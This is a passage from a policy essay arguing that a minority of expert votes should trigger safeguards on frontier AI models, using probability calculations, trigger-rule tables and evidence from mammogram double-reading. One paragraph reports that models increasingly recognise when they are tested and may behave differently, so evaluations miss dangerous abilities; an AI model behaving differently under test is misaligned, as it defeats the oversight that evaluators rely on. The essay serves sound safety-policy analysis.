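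Greenblatt's quarter is four votes in 16. If half the experts would notice a crossing, we would expect about eight yes votes after one, so four votes lower the probability that the model has crossed the threshold from 10% to 5.7%. The share of yes votes has to exceed 27% to raise that probability, or 19% if only 30% of experts would notice. A quarter is therefore not always evidence of a crossing, but Greenblatt's objection to the majority rule holds up well. Seven votes in 16 are short of half, yet they leave a probability of between 33% and 98%, which is too high to rule out a crossing.

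One yes vote among 18 experts is weak evidence under any of these assumptions. It would be stronger evidence if the ability were hard to elicit and hard to imagine. If each expert had a 5% chance of finding the ability when it was present, and a 1% chance of reporting it when it was absent, one yes among the 18 would raise the probability that the system has the ability from 10% to 22%.

To use a vote this way, a developer needs to know how often its experts raise false alarms, how often they notice a real crossing, and how much of their evidence they share. It can estimate the false alarm rate from older models that months of use have shown to fall short of the threshold. In Anthropic's two earliest surveys, none of the 25 answers was a yes. If the false alarm rate were 10%, that would happen only 7% of the time, so the real rate may be lower. At a 5% rate, five yes votes in 16 would mean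 a 91% chance of a crossing, compared with 35% at a 10% rate. How often staff notice a real crossing is much harder to estimate because, by Anthropic's account, none of the models in those surveys had crossed the threshold.

### How likely is likely enough

A developer doesn't have to believe that a model has crossed a threshold before it adds safeguards. Write *C* for the cost of the safeguards, *L* for the loss they would prevent if the model has crossed, and *p* for the probability that it has. Adding the safeguards costs *C* either way. Leaving them off costs nothing if the model is below the threshold and *L* if it isn't, which averages *pL*. The developer should therefore add them when

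*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If the loss is 20 times the cost, the commitment should trigger when the probability passes 5%. With 16 experts, that happens at the fourth yes vote if half of them would notice a crossing, and at the third under either of the other two sets of assumptions in the table. Three or four votes out of 16 is close to Greenblatt's quarter and far below a majority. If half the experts would notice a crossing, the probability is already above 99% when eight say yes.

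The 10% that the developer started with is also above the line, so the developer should add the safeguards even without a survey. On these numbers, the purpose of asking the staff is to find out whether the company can safely leave the safeguards off.

More expensive measures need a higher probability. If a long pause costs ten times as much as the safeguards and prevents the same loss, the line for a pause is 50%. Five yes votes out of 16 would then justify safeguards under every set of assumptions, but would justify a pause only if 30% of the experts would notice a crossing. The line also rises if the safeguards are less effective. If they would stop only half the harm, *L* is halved and the line for safeguards doubles from 5% to 10%.

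The weak point is *L*, because many people think nobody can put a meaningful number on the chance of an AI catastrophe. This matters less for cheap safeguards. Someone who thinks the loss is ten times the cost would set the threshold at 10%, and someone who thinks it is a hundred times the cost would set it at 1%, so neither would wait until half the staff were convinced. For a pause, a tenfold disagreement about *L* could easily change the decision.

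### How the trigger rules compare

A minority trigger has to balance false alarms, where a harmless model sets it off, against misses, where a dangerous one doesn't. With 16 independent experts who each have a 10% chance of wrongly saying yes, the rates are:

| Safeguards required if | False alarms | Misses, if half would notice | Misses, if 30% would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one says yes | 81% | almost none | 0.3% |
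| At least three do | 21% | 0.2% | 10% |
| At least four do | 7% | 1% | 25% |
| At least eight do | under 0.01% | 40% | 93% |

Suppose adding the safeguards counts as a loss of 1, failing to add them after a crossing counts as a loss of 20, and the starting probability of a crossing is still 10%. If half the experts would notice a crossing, the average loss per model is 0.18 with the four-vote trigger and 0.86 when waiting for half the votes. If 30% would notice, the losses are 0.63 and 1.86. Adding the safeguards to every model without a vote gives a loss of 1, which is better than waiting for half the votes if the experts are poor at noticing crossings.

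A developer could also demand proof that the model is safe, hand the dispute to somebody else, or stop until it knows more.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Cost | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Very few | Many, especially if the ability is hard to notice | Low until a miss | Survey people who barely use the model, or word the question narrowly |
| Minority trigger | Some | Few, unless the experts share a blind spot | Safeguards on some harmless models | A few voters agree to say yes, or managers leave out likely dissenters |
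| Rule-out standard | Many, once models pass the tests | Few, if the tests are sound | Safeguards on most strong models | Choose tests that the model will fail |
| Outside arbitration | Fewer than if every split counts | Those the arbiter wrongly dismisses | Time, and access to company secrets | Pick a friendly arbiter, or show them little |
| Pause to gather evidence | Every split causes a delay | Few, if a study can settle the question | Lost use of the model, growing with time | Keep asking for one more study, or keep using the model in-house |

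The rule-out standard has become harder to apply as models have improved. In biology, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this kind of commitment and later led a rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, had expected some of this. He wrote in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) that completely ruling out a dangerous ability will probably never be possible. A developer therefore needs to decide how small a probability counts as ruled out, which would be 5% with the costs above.

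A pause to study the disagreement may not produce an answer in time. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, and found that the results were still ambiguous and that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Even a perfect study may not be worth the wait. If the probability that safeguards are needed is 35%, the developer should already be adding them, at a cost of 1. A perfect study would let the developer skip them 65% of the time, saving 0.65 on average. If the delay costs more than that, the developer would do better to release the model with the safeguards and run the study meanwhile.

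Outside arbitration takes the decision away from people who profit from the model, but a suitable arbiter is hard to find. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explained why Anthropic committed to outside review only at a very high level of capability. The reviewer would see secrets that the company couldn't discuss in public, so the company would have little recourse against an unfair verdict. Many Anthropic employees also have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the review. These problems are real, but they also give a company convenient reasons to keep judging itself.

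### What happens when two radiologists disagree

Cancer screening programmes have measured how informative a split between experts is. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the programme needs a rule for cases where only one of them sees something suspicious.

In Norway two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either gives a 2 or more, they discuss the case and decide whether to call the woman back for further tests, asking a third radiologist if they can't agree. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, examined the results for 487,118 women.

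| Who saw something | Women | Called back | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both radiologists | 14,204 | 10,970 | 2,327 |
| Only one | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 |
| Neither | 437,096 | none | none |

A programme that acted only when both radiologists flagged a scan would have missed 697 of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, or 23%. Yet any particular split was weak evidence of cancer. About 2% of splits led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 16% of cases where both radiologists flagged the scan.

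Some of the dissenters who were overruled in discussion were probably right. The radiologists had split on nine in ten of the cases they discussed and dismissed. The women in the dismissed cases had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer appearing before their next screening, and 2.8 times the odds of a cancer at that screening, compared with women whom both radiologists had cleared. Their absolute risk was still low, with 117 cancers between screenings among 30,242 women.

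A region of the Netherlands used a stricter rule and called back every woman whom either radiologist flagged. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings there. The second radiologist flagged 612 women whom the first had not, and 82 of these women had cancer. By the cost rule, a 13% chance of cancer justifies calling a woman back if missing a cancer is at least 7.5 times as bad as a needless recall. Most people would presumably consider it much worse than that, especially since 69% of the extra women needed only more imaging and no biopsy.

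The benefit may be smaller than the 82 cancers suggest, because some small tumours would never have caused harm. A study in Spain, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso, Carles and colleagues, 2016), used data from 28,636 women. According to Coolen and colleagues, it found no significant rise in detection and concluded that the second reading was not worth its cost.

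Arbitration reduces false alarms. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, reviewed 815 split readings at one screening unit in Northern Ireland. The unit recalled 312 of the women and found 40 cancers, so arbitration spared the other 503 women a recall. According to the background to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, arbitration usually reduces recalls with minimal loss of detected cancers.

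Arbitration works only if the radiologists disagree openly when they see different things. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared second readers who knew the first reader's decision with others who did not. Those who knew seemed to copy some of the decisions to recall. These cases looked like agreement, so they were not sent to arbitration, and more healthy women were recalled. A developer that lets staff discuss a model before they vote could lose useful disagreements in the same way.

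When more than two radiologists read each mammogram, a screening programme can choose how many must flag it before the programme acts. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, simulated this with 101 radiologists' readings of 182 mammograms. On average, a radiologist flagged 76% of the cancers and 34% of the healthy cases. Groups do better than individuals when the share of votes needed to flag a case lies between those two rates. With that share tuned, groups of five caught 86% of the cancers with about as many false alarms as a single radiologist.

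A majority rule worked in that case because 50% lies between 34% and 76%. If experts would notice 30% of real crossings and raise false alarms 10% of the time, the share needed to trigger the commitment should lie between 10% and 30%, and a majority rule is well above that range. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) found more generally that majority voting is often not the best rule when people can make two kinds of error.

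AI developers can't copy the screening programmes' numbers. The typical Norwegian radiologist read about 3,000 mammograms a year, and within two years the programme knew which women had developed cancer. A developer assesses a few models a year and may never learn whether one had crossed a threshold. But when a radiologist is worried, the first step is another examination rather than surgery, and a developer could do something similar. It could let a minority of its staff trigger more testing and inexpensive safeguards, and require stronger evidence for a long pause.

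### The case for acting before experts agree

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, written before he joined Anthropic, gives three reasons not to wait for a mature field of experts to reach a consensus like the one among climate scientists, though many people would rather wait. First, there may not be time, because AI could develop faster than a new field of research. In a pandemic, too, each month of waiting does harm. Second, taking a worrying idea seriously is a good way to find out what is wrong with it, since experts rarely bother to refute an idea that nobody acts on. Third, someone who always insists on consensus is certain to respond late to any danger that a minority sees first.

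These reasons concern whether AI might transform the world this century. On their own, they would also justify acting on almost any alarming theory, because almost any such theory has a few expert supporters. Karnofsky partly answered this objection by asking people to look hard for flaws before acting. For a particular model, the cost rule adds a limit, since a single vote that leaves the probability at 0.003% wouldn't justify even cheap safeguards.

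If-then commitments let people act without first settling their larger disagreement. Karnofsky's example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must not deploy or even store such a model until the developer can stop users from getting that help and protect the model from theft. Both sides can sign, because people who expect this ability soon also expect the commitment to bring safeguards soon, while people who think it is decades away expect the commitment to require little more than testing. The developer can also leave a buffer, as Google DeepMind does with its alert levels.

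If-then commitments work well for disagreements about the future, but they postpone the argument over whether a particular model has the ability.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the choice as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, but one of its findings strengthens the case for acting on dissent. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently, so tests can miss dangerous abilities. Experts who rely on those tests would miss more real crossings, so a "no" vote from them would be weaker evidence that there was no crossing.

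### The case against, and the replies

Karnofsky has also made some of the best arguments on the other side. After working on Anthropic's policy for a year, he warned that a company that paused alone would probably seem to be crying wolf. A developer may lose the ability to show that a risk is low long before it can convince others that the risk is high. Anthropic could still do neither more than nine months after it added its stronger protections against weapons misuse.

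That is a strong argument against one company pausing alone, but a weak one against safeguards that place little burden on the company. Karnofsky himself thought the old policy had pushed Anthropic to build better defences against misuse than it would have otherwise. Dropping a promise can also damage trust. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and said he regarded the change as a broken promise.

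A trigger that requires a burdensome response may also distort the judgements it depends on. Karnofsky said he had felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, because the old policy would have required a pause, although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes the same incentive. If such pressure halved the chance that an expert votes yes when a threshold has really been crossed, from 50% to 25%, the four-vote trigger would miss 40% of crossings instead of 1%. Secret ballots would help, and so would making the first response mild enough that nobody has much reason to avoid it.

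Dissenters can have motives too, and a minority trigger is especially vulnerable to those who want it to go off. Suppose three of the 16 experts want AI development to slow down and would say yes about any model. The four-vote trigger then needs only one more vote, and its false alarm rate rises from 7% to 75%. Three who always say no would raise the miss rate only from 1% to about 5%, if half of the others would notice a crossing. A developer can guard against this by asking each dissenter for evidence that colleagues can check, such as a recorded run in which the model did the work. That would be unfair to someone with a well-founded suspicion but no demonstration yet, so the developer should also provide time and computing power to look for one.

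Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems are already useful in healthcare, science and education, so delaying a model also means a loss for people who would have benefited from it. The cost rule can include this loss in *C*, which raises the threshold. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a long delay than for a filter, but it doesn't justify requiring half the votes for either.

People who distrust forecasts of AI risk often prefer measures that would be useful whichever experts are right. Controls on the materials needed for a biological attack, such as synthetic DNA, would make an attack harder whether the attacker got help from a model or a textbook. Bengio and colleagues call layering such measures defence in depth, and compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together against a disease. A government can start on these measures without knowing what any one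 model can do.

But such controls don't replace a trigger. Controls on DNA do nothing about a model that can break into computer networks or speed up AI research, and many such controls depend on governments and suppliers that a developer can't direct. The developer still has to decide whether to release its model.

### What evidence would decide between them

Much of this argument depends on rates that developers could measure. They could record every expert's vote before discussion, then check a year later, when more is known about the model, which votes were right. Because real crossings are rare, they could also run a blind trial. Staff would try two unlabelled models in their own work and say which one can do a particular job, when one is already known to be able to do it. The share who answer correctly would roughly indicate how many would notice a real crossing, although an ability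 that is easy to verify may also be easier to notice.

A developer that adds safeguards as a precaution should also record their downsides. It could publish how many legitimate requests the safeguards blocked, how much they delayed the release, and whether staff and customers took the next warning less seriously. If people did take it less seriously, the critics' fear of false alarms would be justified, and the trigger should require more votes.

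The most useful test would copy the Norwegian study and follow up on cases where the company overruled dissenters. Suppose a quarter of the staff say a model has a dangerous ability and the company decides that it doesn't. Outside testers could re-examine such models six months later with better tools, along with models that nobody had flagged. If they found the ability equally often in both groups, the minority's votes would have added no information about which models had it, and the company would be right to stop acting on them.
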